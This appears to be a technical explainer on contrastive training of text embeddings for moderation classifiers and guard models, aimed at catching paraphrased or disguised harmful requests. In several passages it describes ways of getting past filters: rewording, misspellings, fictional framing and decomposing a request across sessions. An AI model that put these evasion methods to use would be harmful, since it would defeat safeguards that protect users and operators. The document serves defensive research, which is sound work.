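# Contrastive training of intent-invariant text embeddings for detecting reworded harmful requests

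## Moderation classifiers, text embeddings and the problem of rewording

Intent-invariant text embeddings are vectors (lists of numbers) that represent text and stay nearly the same when a request is reworded but its intent doesn't change. Intent here means what a request asks for, which an annotator or a model always judges from the text. Researchers want these embeddings for moderation classifiers, the models that label requests or responses as harmful or harmless, because a classifier that catches a harmful request can miss it once somebody has paraphrased, misspelled or disguised it. One proposed remedy is contrastive training, which adjusts the encoder, the network that turns text into a vector, until different wordings of one request get similar vectors and requests with different aims get distant ones.

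### Where the classifier sits

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a separate classifier supplements that training. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the classifier as an extra layer that blocks or flags content without changing the underlying model. A classifier that is a language model fine-tuned for this task is usually called a guard model.

A moderation classifier can check the request before it reaches the language model, the answer afterward, or both. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, distinguish prompt moderation, which judges the user's request, from response moderation, which judges the answer given the request. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), the system returns a standard refusal if its input classifier labels a query unsafe, and otherwise passes the query to the language model. Blocking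 a query this way also saves the computation needed to generate an answer. But some harm only appears in the answer. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, a report from the company Astroware AI, describe a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer drifts, several paragraphs in, into instructions for synthesis. Rewording is mostly a problem for prompt moderation, because the user controls the wording of the request.

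### From text to vector

An encoder first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a vector. The network's layers then mix information between tokens, so that the vector for "bank" comes out differently beside "river" than beside "loan". This leaves one vector per token, and a pooling step has to reduce them to one vector for the whole text. Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, write the simplest version as an average:

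e = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

where hᵢ is the vector of the i-th token and n is the number of tokens. The result e is the text's embedding, 384 numbers long in their system. Other designs keep only the last token's vector, as *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) does with the 4,096 numbers that the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B produces, or take a weighted average with learned weights.

The standard way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

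cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The dot product u · v multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. An imaginary encoder that produces only two numbers might give "How do I bake bread?" the vector (0.8, 0.6), "What's the way to make a loaf?" the vector (0.6, 0.8), and "When does the last train leave?" the vector (−0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1, so the denominator is 1. The two baking questions have a similarity of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. The first baking question and the train question have a similarity of −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, a right angle. Doubling a vector's length doesn't change its cosine similarity to other vectors, so Ahmed and colleagues rescale every embedding to length 1, after which the dot product alone gives the cosine.

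### From vector to verdict

Logistic regression, a linear classifier, multiplies each number in the embedding x by a weight, then sums the products and adds a constant, z = w · x + b. It converts z into a probability of harm, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the system blocks the request if p reaches a chosen threshold. This threshold defines a flat boundary through the embedding space, with requests classified as harmful on one side. Ahmed and colleagues set the threshold at 0.25 by default; lowering it to 0.03 blocks more requests, including harmless ones. The encoder does not need to be trained for this task. *NYUAD at ArGuard Shared Tasks* (2026) reports good results on Arabic prompts from logistic regression applied to embeddings from an off-the-shelf OpenAI model.

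Another rule uses class prototypes, which are the average embedding of known harmful examples and the average embedding of known harmless ones. A new request gets the label of the nearer prototype. Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, apply this rule to the internal vectors of the language model being protected. They replace ordinary distance with Mahalanobis distance, which gives differences more weight in directions where the examples vary little. They report that as few as 1,000 training examples give accuracy similar to that of guard models.

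*A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) shows that collecting only harmless examples and flagging texts far from their average can make harmful texts look safer than harmless ones. For example, if the harmless average is (0.6, 0) and the harmful average is (0.8, 0.1), then along the direction of the harmless average, harmless texts score 0.6 on average and harmful texts score 0.8. Using both averages and scoring each text by cos(x, harmful average) − cos(x, harmless average) corrects this by giving harmful texts the higher average score. For embeddings of length 1, this difference is again a weighted sum of the entries of x, so the two-prototype rule is a linear classifier whose weights come from the averages.

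The system can also skip the averaging and compare a new text with individual stored cases. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, built such a system at the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, with a library of 40,000 labelled cases. It retrieves the 16 cases most similar to a new post. Each case counts as a vote for its own label, but only if its cosine similarity to the post reaches a threshold stored with that case. The post receives the label with the most votes, mean similarity breaks ties, and a post that no case matches closely enough goes to a human. When the policy changes, staff relabel cases and don't retrain the encoder. The paper calls this training-free, but only the policy updates avoid training. The system embeds a structured summary of each post, and the model that writes the summaries needed 100,000 annotated posts for training.

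All of these rules use only the embedding, so the verdict changes if a rewording moves the vector across the boundary, closer to the wrong average, or below a stored case's similarity threshold. Working on the encoder is attractive because an encoder that kept the vector in place would protect all of the rules at once.

### Recall, false alarms and base rates

Recall is the share of harmful requests that a classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Evaluating a classifier requires both. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, OpenAI's moderation endpoint had a false positive rate near zero but blocked only 46% of the harmful medical queries. The false positive rate also depends heavily on which harmless texts the evaluators choose. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which studies filters trained on data derived from a written set of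 rules, reports a rate of 1.50% on the chemistry questions in the MMLU exam benchmark and 26.05% on the harder chemistry questions in the GPQA benchmark.

Both figures change with the threshold. ROC-AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. If two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the harmful request scores higher in three of the four pairings, and the ROC-AUC is 0.75. On two collections of human-labelled responses (not requests), Kadadekar measured a ROC-AUC of 0.46 to 0.55 for similarity to the harmless average alone, and 0.63 to 0.84 for a linear classifier on the same embeddings. A deployed filter, however, runs at one threshold, normally one with few false alarms. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) therefore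 also compares guards by their recall at a fixed, low false positive rate, which is closer to what an operator needs to know.

Whether a classifier's false positive rate is low enough depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 incoming requests are harmful. A classifier with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate catches 90 of them, but also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless requests. Its precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful, is therefore 90 out of 2,088, or about 4%. On a test set with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, the same classifier would have a precision of about 98%, so precision on a balanced benchmark is a poor guide to precision on live traffic.

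In the same example, raising recall to 100% would lift precision only to about 5%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would lift it to 47%. An encoder that helps catch reworded harmful requests could easily leave the operator worse off if it also causes harmless requests on neighbouring topics to be flagged. However, *TRACE* (2026) points out that a guard can achieve high precision by flagging only a small part of the unsafe content. Many papers report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either of them is low.

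### What training on labels rewards

The usual loss for training a classifier is cross-entropy. For one text with label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and predicted probability p it is

L = −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

A harmful text adds 0.11 to the loss if the classifier assigns it p = 0.9, and 2.30 if it assigns p = 0.1. Training adjusts the weights, often including the encoder's, to reduce the total loss. Any feature that predicts the label helps reduce it, and a single word may be enough.

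A harmless example is a filter that must flag questions about baking bread. Its training set has 100 baking questions, 90 of which contain the word "bread", and 100 other questions, 2 of which contain it. A classifier that uses only this word can assign a probability of 98% to texts with the word and 9% to texts without it. Its average loss is 0.21, compared with 0.69 for a constant guess of 50%, and at a threshold of one half it labels 188 of the 200 texts correctly. However, it assigns only 9% to "What's the way to make a loaf?" and "How do I bake br3ad?", and 98% to a question about the phrase "bread and circuses". More varied training data would weaken this shortcut, but the loss itself does not penalize using it.

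Guard models flag harmless requests and miss harmful ones. Lenin and colleagues list false alarms on "coke" meaning the drink, "shoot" meaning photography, and "kill the lights". Choi and colleagues describe a request to conceal "haircuts", the finance term for risk-based reductions in an asset's stated value, which a general-purpose guard may pass because the word looks harmless. Lek and colleagues found that moving the phrase "credit card details" to another place in a prompt could reverse a guard's classification.

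The clearest measurement of such a shortcut comes from HaloGuard's first round of training, though it concerns responses. Of 144,721 unsafe responses in the training data, 141,599 were harmful from the first token, so a guard could keep its loss low by judging the prompt and ignoring the answer. When Lenin and colleagues tested the guard on pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer to the same prompt, it got 13.9% of the pairs right. By the company's own measurements, further training on 106,043 responses built around these failures, followed by averaging the old and new weights, raised the mean F1 on six benchmarks from 72.8 to 83.6.

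Better data can remove a particular false cue. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes generating pairs of prompts with similar wording and opposite labels for Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models. One pair sets a question about making a bomb beside "How to make a cake", so that "make" would not count as evidence of harm. Developers can also add reworded copies of harmful requests under the same label, but this only indirectly pushes the encoder to embed them close together. Each term of the cross-entropy sum contains one text and its label, never two versions of a request, so the model can classify each version correctly by a different cue while their embeddings stay far apart. Training then does not ensure that a new wording is embedded near the other versions, and guard models do change some of their labels under paraphrase.

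### How developers train guard models in 2026

Most current guard models learn from labels, in one of two forms. The more common form, as Lek and colleagues describe it, is a language model fine-tuned to read the conversation and predict a single verdict token, "safe" or "unsafe". The other adds a small classification layer that takes the network's vectors as input and is trained with cross-entropy. Qwen3Guard comes in both forms. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) used the classification approach with an encoder of only 0.3 billion parameters, which reached an average F1 of 87.7 on harmful prompts, against 89.4 for the best of the much larger guards they compared. Some developers have the guard write out its reasoning before the verdict, but the evidence on whether this helps is mixed. Na trained the same 1.24-billion-parameter model on the same data with and without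 reasoning and got F1 scores of 81.35 and 81.42, while *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its reasoning guard beats non-reasoning ones, most robustly on data unlike the training set. Lek and colleagues instead train a model to score how well each label explains the text. Contrastive training is another option, and developers can combine it with a classification layer, prototypes or stored cases because its loss acts on the embeddings and compares texts with one another.

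## What it means for an embedding to ignore phrasing and keep intent

Let f be the encoder, x a request, and T a set of rewordings that leave the intent of x unchanged, such as replacing words with synonyms, reordering clauses or adding typing errors. An intent-invariant embedding meets two conditions, where α is some high similarity and β a lower one:

- Invariance: cos(f(t(x)), f(x)) ≥ α for every rewording t in T.
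- Separation: cos(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ β whenever x and x′ have different intents.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. If the encoder gives every text the same vector, each rewording has a similarity of exactly 1 to the original, so invariance holds perfectly. But any classifier then gives every request the same score, and its ROC-AUC is 0.5. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) describes this degenerate solution, known as collapse. Contrastive losses prevent it by pushing negative pairs apart. If the encoder instead gave each distinct text its own random direction, different intents would be far apart, because random vectors with hundreds of entries are nearly perpendicular. But two wordings of the same intent would also be far apart.

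How high α must be depends on the classifier. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between u and v is 2 − 2 cos(u, v), so the similarity of 0.96 between the two baking questions earlier means a distance of √0.08, or about 0.28. A linear classifier's score z can change by at most this distance times the length of its weight vector w. If w has length 5, z can change by up to 1.41, which is enough to lower the probability of harm from 0.80 to just below 0.5, so a similarity of 0.96 doesn't guarantee the same verdict.

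The invariance condition also covers every rewording in T, while training only lowers the average loss over the rewordings in the training set. Someone trying to get past a filter needs only one rewording that moves the vector far enough.

The name "intent-invariant" is misleading. In mathematics, a function is invariant to a change if the change doesn't affect its output, so an embedding that is invariant to intent would ignore intent. Researchers want the reverse, an embedding that is invariant to wording and sensitive to intent. *Cross Paraphrastic Invariance Learning for Hallucination Detection* (2026), which concerns claims that a source document doesn't support, follows the normal convention and calls its embedding space "paraphrase-invariant" and "document-sensitive".

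### What counts as the same intent

Two requests can share a topic but have opposite intents. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) uses such pairs, for example a request for help embezzling an employer's funds and a similarly worded request for help handling them honestly. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) controls the comparison more tightly. Each set contains a benign, a dual-use and a malicious prompt matched on underlying task, specificity and complexity, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use prompt. An encoder that had learned only topics would embed all the prompts in a set close together.

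General semantic similarity, which compares the overall meaning of two texts, is closer to what a filter needs but not the same. "How do I get dough to rise?" and "How do I stop dough from rising?" share most of their meaning but ask for opposite things. Conversely, someone might write three sentences about a birthday party and then ask how to bake bread. Most of that text is about the party, but the intent is the same as in "How do I bake bread?"

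Agreement on the harmful/harmless label is a much weaker relation, since two harmful requests may have nothing else in common. Between the single request and the binary label lies the kind of harm, so there are three grains at which two texts can count as the same. Take an imaginary filter that must flag cooking instructions and sorts them into kinds such as baking and frying:

| Compared with "How do I bake bread?" | Same request | Same kind | Same label |
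|---|---|---|---|
| "What's the way to make a loaf?" | yes | yes | yes |
| "How long do scones need in the oven?" | no | yes | yes |
| "How do I fry an egg?" | no | no | yes |
| "Who invented sliced bread?" | no | no | no |

*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) starts with the coarsest grouping. It treats two prompts as a positive pair if both are harmful or both are harmless, and as a negative pair otherwise. An encoder could fit this perfectly by mapping every prompt to one of two vectors, which would be enough for a classifier as long as the policy stayed the same. But the harmless prompts share only the fact that no rule prohibits them, and nothing in the training determines where the encoder will place a new kind of harmful prompt. An operator who changed the policy would also have to retrain the encoder, because its vectors would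 no longer distinguish the requests that the new policy treats differently. Relabelling works in CaseLaw, the system with 40,000 stored cases, only because its embeddings still distinguish between cases.

The definition above uses the finest grain, at which the encoder learns which texts make the same request but not which requests are harmful. A classifier has to learn that afterward, but it can draw the boundary between harmful and harmless requests anywhere without losing the protection against rewording. Annotators can also record more than one grain. For example, in *Paved with True Intents* (2026), a model works out the intent and the categories of harm, then writes the intent and the harmful/unharmful label in separate fields.

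### The content–style theorem

Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that training on pairs can, under certain assumptions, produce an encoder that keeps exactly what the two members of a pair share. They had images in mind, but the argument is general. They suppose that hidden variables generate each observation. Some of these, the content c, stay the same when a developer alters the observation to make a training partner for it. The rest, the style s, may change. If m is the process that turns hidden variables into an observation, then a training pair is

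x = m(c, s) and x̃ = m(c, s̃)

For text, c would be the intent and s the wording. The encoder f outputs as many numbers as there are content variables, each between 0 and 1, and training minimises

L(f) = E‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖² − H(f(x))

The first term is the average squared distance between partners. H is the entropy of the outputs. It is highest when they spread evenly over the available space, so subtracting it penalises collapse. The paper links this loss to InfoNCE, which behaves like the sum of these two terms as the number of negatives grows.

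The theorem needs three main assumptions. The process m must be smooth and invertible, so an observation fully determines its content and style. The hidden variables must have a smooth probability density that is positive almost everywhere, so no combination of content and style is ruled out. Each style variable must have some chance of changing between partners, although it needn't change in every pair and may change only together with other style variables. The theorem allows content and style to be dependent, which matters for language because what people ask for influences the words they use.

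Any f that minimises L then satisfies f(x) = h(c) for some invertible function h, so the embedding contains all of the information about content and nothing else. The proof first constructs an encoder that depends only on content and spreads its outputs evenly. This encoder has zero distance between partners and the highest possible entropy, so every other minimiser must have both properties too. If a minimiser also depended on some style variable, some partners would get different outputs, because that variable sometimes changes between partners, and their average distance would not be zero. The output therefore depends only on content, and because it is evenly spread, different contents can't share the same output.

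In simulations with five content and five style variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues could predict the content from the embedding with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.98 to 1.00. For style, R² was 0.07 or less when all the variables were independent. It rose to 0.37 when the content variables depended on each other and so did the style variables, and to 0.80 when content also influenced style. Some of that last rise is unavoidable, because an embedding that captures the content then also carries information about the style. An embedding of intent would likewise carry some information about typical wording.

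#### What the training pairs leave constant

The theorem defines content as whatever stays the same within each training pair, so a feature of wording that never differs between partners counts as content. Suppose a training set has four equally common intents, and half of the texts for each intent are in capitals. An encoder that records only the intent has 4 equally likely outputs, or 2 bits of entropy. One that also records capitalisation has 8 outputs and 3 bits. If no pair mixes capitals with lower case, both encoders give partners identical vectors, and the loss is lower for the one that records capitalisation. Once some pairs mix them, that encoder gives the partners in those pairs different vectors, which adds a penalty to the loss. The theorem concerns continuous variables, but the trade-off is the same.

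In an experiment on rendered images of seven kinds of object, contrastive training produced an embedding that captured the background colour but not the object. The partners were small random crops of the same picture, so they still shared that colour. The embedding predicted the colour perfectly, with an R² of 1.00, but a classifier using the embedding identified the object with a score of only 0.14, about what guessing among seven classes gives. Adding colour distortion to the crops raised the classifier's score to 1.00. The encoder had used the easiest feature that the partners shared, and it learned the object only when colour no longer helped to match the partners.

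If every training pair for a moderation encoder is in English, correctly spelled and phrased as a question, nothing in the loss pushes the encoder to ignore language, spelling or sentence form. It may then place a misspelled or Spanish version of a known request far from the original. But if the program that writes the paraphrases sometimes drops a "not" or tones a request down, the pairs train the encoder to ignore a difference in intent.

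Later work still emphasizes variation in style. *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2023) extends the theorem to pairs from different media and also gives every style variable a positive probability of changing. *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) loosens other conditions but describes sufficiently diverse styles as a standard assumption in this literature.

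#### How much carries over to text

The theorem is weaker support for a text encoder than the paper's title suggests. It assumes unlimited data, a perfectly minimised loss and continuous variables, whereas words are discrete. It also requires the embedding to have exactly as many dimensions as there are content variables. Nobody knows how many content variables requests have, and text embeddings typically have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. In the paper's simulations, encoders with more dimensions than content variables stored style in the extra ones, because this raised the entropy of the output.

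The theorem doesn't guarantee the separation condition either. An invertible h gives different intents different vectors, but these may be arbitrarily close together, and a linear classifier may be unable to separate the harmful ones from the rest. The function h can also mix content factors, since *Variance Fingerprints* (2026) shows that paired views alone don't always separate them. Developers therefore can't expect, for example, the subject of a request and the type of help requested to occupy separate entries of the vector.

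In *From Shallow to Deep*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) apply the theorem to safety, treating intent as content and wording as style. They train a small network on a language model's internal vectors, using a loss of the same form. Their version assumes that intent and style are independent, an assumption von Kügelgen and colleagues avoided, and they try to construct training data that satisfies it. However, the data they describe contain four kinds of variant for harmful queries and only two for safe ones, so the kind of variant still partly reveals the intent.

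### Keeping the framing as evidence

An embedding that ignores wording may discard useful evidence, because the wording can itself be suspicious. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) separates a prompt into a goal, which is what is requested, and a framing, which is how the request is presented. It uses the framing to detect jailbreaks, prompts written to get a language model to do what it would normally refuse. (ICLR 2026 lists the paper as *Disentangling goal and framing for detecting LLM jailbreaks*.) In the paper's account, the language model complies if ω(F) · (r − b) exceeds a threshold, where r and b list the rewards and penalties of carrying out the task and ω(F) is a set of weights that depends on the framing F. A new framing can therefore turn a refusal into compliance even if the goal stays the same, which leaves r − b unchanged.

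The ReDAct module attaches two small networks to a layer of a language model whose own weights stay fixed. One outputs a goal vector and the other a framing vector. They are trained with two InfoNCE losses. The first pulls together the goal vectors of prompts with the same goal but different framings, and the second pulls together the framing vectors of prompts with the same framing but different goals. A penalty on the squared dot product of the two vectors discourages them from storing the same information, and a third network is trained to reconstruct the layer's original output from both, so that little of the information in that output is lost. The training pairs come from GoalFrameBench, a set of 6,269 prompts built mostly by having GPT-4.1 vary the goal or the framing of existing prompts. It yields 86,824 pairs with a common goal and 89,419 with a common framing. The dataset was not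 released with the preprint.

The separation is only partial. For Llama-3-8B, the goal explains 37% of the variance in the goal vector, and the framing explains 18%. In the framing vector, the framing explains 22% and the goal 18%. Farzam and colleagues argue that complete separation is neither possible nor desirable, because many framings make no sense with many goals, and a detector may need information about how the two interact.

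The FrameShield detector uses only the framing vector. It takes about 1,200 benign prompts as a reference, rescales their framing vectors so that every direction has the same variance, and drops the directions that accounted for 80% of the variance before rescaling. It scores a new prompt by its squared distance from the benign average in the remaining directions and flags the prompt if the score exceeds the 95th percentile. One version uses the language model's last layer, and the other uses 250 labelled prompts to choose the layer where harmful and benign scores differ most.

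On GoalFrameBench, the version with a chosen layer had an accuracy of 0.74 to 0.94 across eight language models. It beat JBShield, an earlier detector based on internal vectors, on all eight, where JBShield scored 0.59 to 0.75. The last-layer version scored 0.58 on Llama2-7B, below JBShield's 0.73. When the researchers tested the chosen-layer version on categories of goals that were missing from the reference set, accuracy rose for three models and fell for five, most sharply for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.94 to 0.65. These drops weaken the claim that a detector based on framing automatically generalises to new goals. The paper doesn't report a measured false positive rate, but a threshold at the 95th percentile implies about 5% on prompts like those in the reference set. At that rate, in the earlier example with 100 harmful requests among 100,000, precision would be about 2% even if the detector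 caught every harmful request.

These results suggest that framing carries evidence, but it's less clear how much of the accuracy comes from it. GoalFrameBench places harmless goals in the same sort of fictional scenes as harmful ones. For example, one benign request asks for a chapter in which office workers plan a safe way home after drinking. A vector that contained only framing would be the same for a harmful and a harmless request in the same scene, so no detector could use it to separate them. Some of FrameShield's accuracy may therefore come from information about the goal that leaks into the framing vector.

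Whether an embedding should discard wording depends on who controls the wording. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that style can help with a task when it correlates with the answer, but that using content alone is optimal if an adversary may change the style. A chatbot's user controls the framing completely, so an attacker who learns that elaborate fiction raises the filter's score can write plainly, while novelists still trigger the filter. Framing seems useful as an additional signal for attacks that already circulate, but a poor basis for the verdict alone. A system can keep both intent and framing by computing an intent embedding and storing the framing separately, as ReDAct does.

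A harder problem is that researchers disagree about what counts as framing. GoalFrameBench treats a claim that a request is for education or a film script as framing, which an encoder of goals should ignore. In *OpenSafeIntent*, the task stays the same and the "intent framing" determines whether a prompt is benign or malicious. An encoder trained on GoalFrameBench-style pairs would learn to erase the distinctions that *OpenSafeIntent* draws. Developers therefore have to decide whether a stated purpose is part of the intent before they build training pairs. A purpose that can't be verified is a weak reason to treat two requests differently.

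### Hard cases

An encoder takes only text as input, so it gives identical texts identical vectors. If a nurse and a poisoner ask in the same words which two medicines are dangerous together, no function of the text can tell them apart. Their requests have the same intent, judged from the text, but different purposes. If 2% of the people who send this question mean harm, a filter that passes it misses all of them, and one that blocks it stops 49 harmless people for each harmful one. Treating purpose as part of the content would also break the theorem's assumption that an observation determines its content. Only information from outside the text, such as who is asking, could help distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones with the same wording.

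A paraphrase that softens a request until it is no longer harmful is different, because the wording changes and a function of the text can respond to it. But T is hard to define. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* contains five similarly worded requests that move in steps from planning a monthly budget to laundering money. If an annotator accepted each of the four steps as a rewording that keeps the intent, a perfectly invariant embedding would give the first and last requests the same vector. Even if the embedding only had to keep each request within 16 degrees of the next, the first and last could be no more than 64 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of at least 0.44. T therefore can't include every small change, and somebody has to decide which step alters the intent. *OpenSafeIntent* has a model classify the intent of each generated prompt and discards sets that still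 fail after revision.

People also quote or discuss harmful requests without making them. "Translate 'How do I bake bread?' into French" contains a baking question but asks for a translation. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) describes how systems that miss this distinction misclassify people who quote hateful language to object to it. A function of the text can distinguish quoting a request from making one if its input includes the words around the quotation. But quotation marks or a fictional narrator don't make a request harmless, and the paper warns that harmful content could be disguised as counterspeech to avoid detection. A workable test is to consider what a full answer would contain. A translation of the baking question would contain no recipe, but a scene in which a character explains every step of baking a loaf would.

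Finally, someone can split a request into fragments, none of which reveals their shared purpose. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) labels the underlying intent as harmful or benign, since each query may look benign by itself. Recovering a purpose that isn't in a fragment's text requires a function of several fragments, and even that only sometimes works. The proposed defence retrieves related queries and shows them to a guard model. The paper evaluates retrieval by whether it recovers the intent, which ordinary semantic similarity doesn't measure. Retrieving five queries instead of one raised recall for every combination of trained retriever and guard. However, recall for one guard, Qwen3-14B, levelled off at around 0.59, or 0.62 when it was given queries known to share the intent.

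## The SimCLR objective and the InfoNCE loss, applied to text

A contrastive loss promotes invariance by raising the similarity within positive pairs, and separation by lowering it within negative pairs. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, a contrastive training method for images. SimCLR makes a positive pair by randomly cropping, recolouring and blurring the same picture twice. For text, two wordings of one request replace the two altered images, and the rest of the method carries over almost unchanged.

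### One training step

1. Draw a batch of N requests from the training set.
2. Make two versions of each request, called views, for instance by paraphrasing it.
3. Pass all 2N views through the encoder f, which gives each an embedding h.
4. Pass each h through a small second network, the projection head g, which gives a vector z. SimCLR's head computes z = W₂ σ(W₁h), where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned weights and σ replaces negative numbers with zero.
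5. Rescale every z to length 1.
6. Compute the cosine similarity between every two of the 2N vectors z.
7. Compute the loss from these similarities, and adjust the weights of f and g to lower it.

Training repeats these steps with new batches. The loss does not use the harmful/harmless labels, only which two views came from the same request. It treats those two as a positive pair and views of different requests as negative pairs, even if the requests share an intent.

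### The loss for one pair

For an anchor i and its partner j, the loss is

ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

where sim is cosine similarity, τ is the temperature, and the sum runs over every k other than i. That makes 2N − 1 candidates for each anchor, namely its partner and 2(N − 1) negatives. The fraction is a probability, so the loss is the cross-entropy of a multiple-choice question: which of these candidates is the other version of the anchor? Each view takes a turn as the anchor, and the batch loss is the average over all 2N turns. Chen and colleagues call this loss NT-Xent, but it is InfoNCE with cosine similarity and a temperature.

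The smallest batch has two requests, which gives each anchor two negatives. Suppose one request is about bread and the other about eggs, and early in training the anchor "How do I bake bread?" has a similarity of 0.8 to its partner, "What's the way to make a loaf?". One negative, "How do I fry an egg?", has a similarity of 0.6 because it also starts with "How do I". The other, "Best method for an egg in a pan", has a similarity of 0.1.

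At τ = 0.1, the three exponentials are e⁸ = 2,981 for the partner, e⁶ = 403 for the closer negative and e¹ = 2.7 for the other. The partner's probability is 2,981 / 3,387 = 0.88, and the loss is −log 0.88, or about 0.13. At τ = 0.5 the exponentials are 4.95, 3.32 and 1.22, the partner's probability falls to 0.52, and the loss rises to about 0.65.

Rescaling the vectors in step 5 prevents the network from lowering the loss just by making its vectors longer. With raw dot products, it could keep doing this without changing any angle once the partner had the highest score. When Chen and colleagues removed the rescaling, the network picked the right partner up to 92.1% of the time, compared with 87.8% for their best rescaled version, but the embeddings were worse. A linear classifier trained on them recognised the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with about 57%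 accuracy, compared with 64.4% for the rescaled version.

### Temperature and the closest negatives

How hard the loss pushes on each negative follows from its gradient. Write sₚ for the partner's similarity and sₖ for that of candidate k. Then

ℓ = −sₚ/τ + log Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ)

If pₖ is the probability assigned to candidate k, differentiating gives

- for a negative k: ∂ℓ/∂sₖ = pₖ/τ
- for the partner: ∂ℓ/∂sₚ = −(1 − pₚ)/τ

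Training moves against the gradient, so it lowers the similarity of every negative and raises that of the partner. Wang and Liu (2020) point out in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* that the pull on the partner equals the sum of the pushes on the negatives. Each negative's share of the push is therefore its exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the negatives, excluding the partner. In the example at τ = 0.1, the closer egg question receives 403.4 / (403.4 + 2.7), or 99.3%, of the push.

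| | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the partner | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Loss | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Pull on the partner | 1.20 | 0.96 |
| Push on the negative at 0.6 | 1.19 | 0.70 |
| Push on the negative at 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Closer negative's share of the push | 99.3% | 73.1% |

The ratio between the two pushes is exp((0.6 − 0.1)/τ), which is 148 at the lower temperature and 2.7 at the higher one. In this batch the concentrated push is useful, since the closer negative resembles the anchor only in phrasing. But the closest negative could instead be another question about baking bread, and the loss would push it away just as hard. A low temperature separates texts well but also pushes apart those that mean the same thing, a tradeoff Wang and Liu call the uniformity–tolerance dilemma.

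The best temperature τ lies between the extremes and has to be found by trial. As τ approaches zero, only the closest negative counts, and Wang and Liu's image models learned nothing useful with that version of the loss. As τ grows without limit, the loss pushes every negative away equally, however far away it already is, and the models did much worse than with an ordinary temperature. Chen and colleagues got their best ImageNet accuracy at τ = 0.1, with lower accuracy at 0.05 (59.7%) and 1 (58.0%). *SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021), which adapts the method to sentences, scored its encoders by rank correlation with people's ratings of how similar two sentences are. The score was 86.2 at τ = 0.05, 82.0 at 0.1 and 64.0 at 1.

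Temperature also determines how close together the two versions of a request end up. The loss depends on how much more similar the partner is to the anchor than the negatives are, so it can be almost zero while the partner is still some distance from the anchor. Take a batch of 64 requests in which the partner has a similarity of 0.8 and all 126 negatives are orthogonal to the anchor. At τ = 0.1 the loss is 0.04, and training barely pulls the two versions closer. At τ = 0.5 the loss is still 3.3. A similarity of 0.8 would be a poor result for a filter, because even at 0.96 a linear classifier can classify the two versions differently. A low InfoNCE loss is therefore weak evidence that an encoder meets the invariance condition, and developers need to measure the similarities directly.

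### InfoNCE and mutual information

*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced the name InfoNCE for the loss it used to train networks to recognise the true continuation of a sequence among randomly drawn alternatives. "NCE" stands for noise-contrastive estimation, an older technique that also compares real data with random samples. "Info" refers to mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reveals about another.

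Van den Oord and colleagues showed that if the exponential in the formula could take any positive value, the loss would be lowest when that value, for an anchor x and a candidate y, was proportional to p(y | x) / p(y). This ratio is how much more often y occurs as the partner of x than it occurs overall. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common intents and partners are random wordings of the same intent. The ratio is then 1,000 for every text that shares the anchor's intent and 0 for every other text, whatever their wording. So with ideal training pairs, the ideal score depends only on intent. Cosine similarity can only approximate this score, since exp(sim/τ) never reaches zero.

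The same paper connects the loss to mutual information through a bound,

I(x; y) ≥ log K − L

where K is the number of candidates, including the partner, and L is the average loss. Lowering the loss raises the right-hand side, so training maximises a lower limit on the information that the two views share. But L can't be negative, so the right-hand side can never exceed log K. A batch of 64 requests gives each anchor 127 candidates, and log₂ 127 is about 7 bits. SimCLR's largest batch, of 8,192 pictures, gives 14 bits. Identifying one intent among a million equally common ones takes about 20 bits. (The bound also assumes that negatives are independent draws, while SimCLR's come in pairs.)

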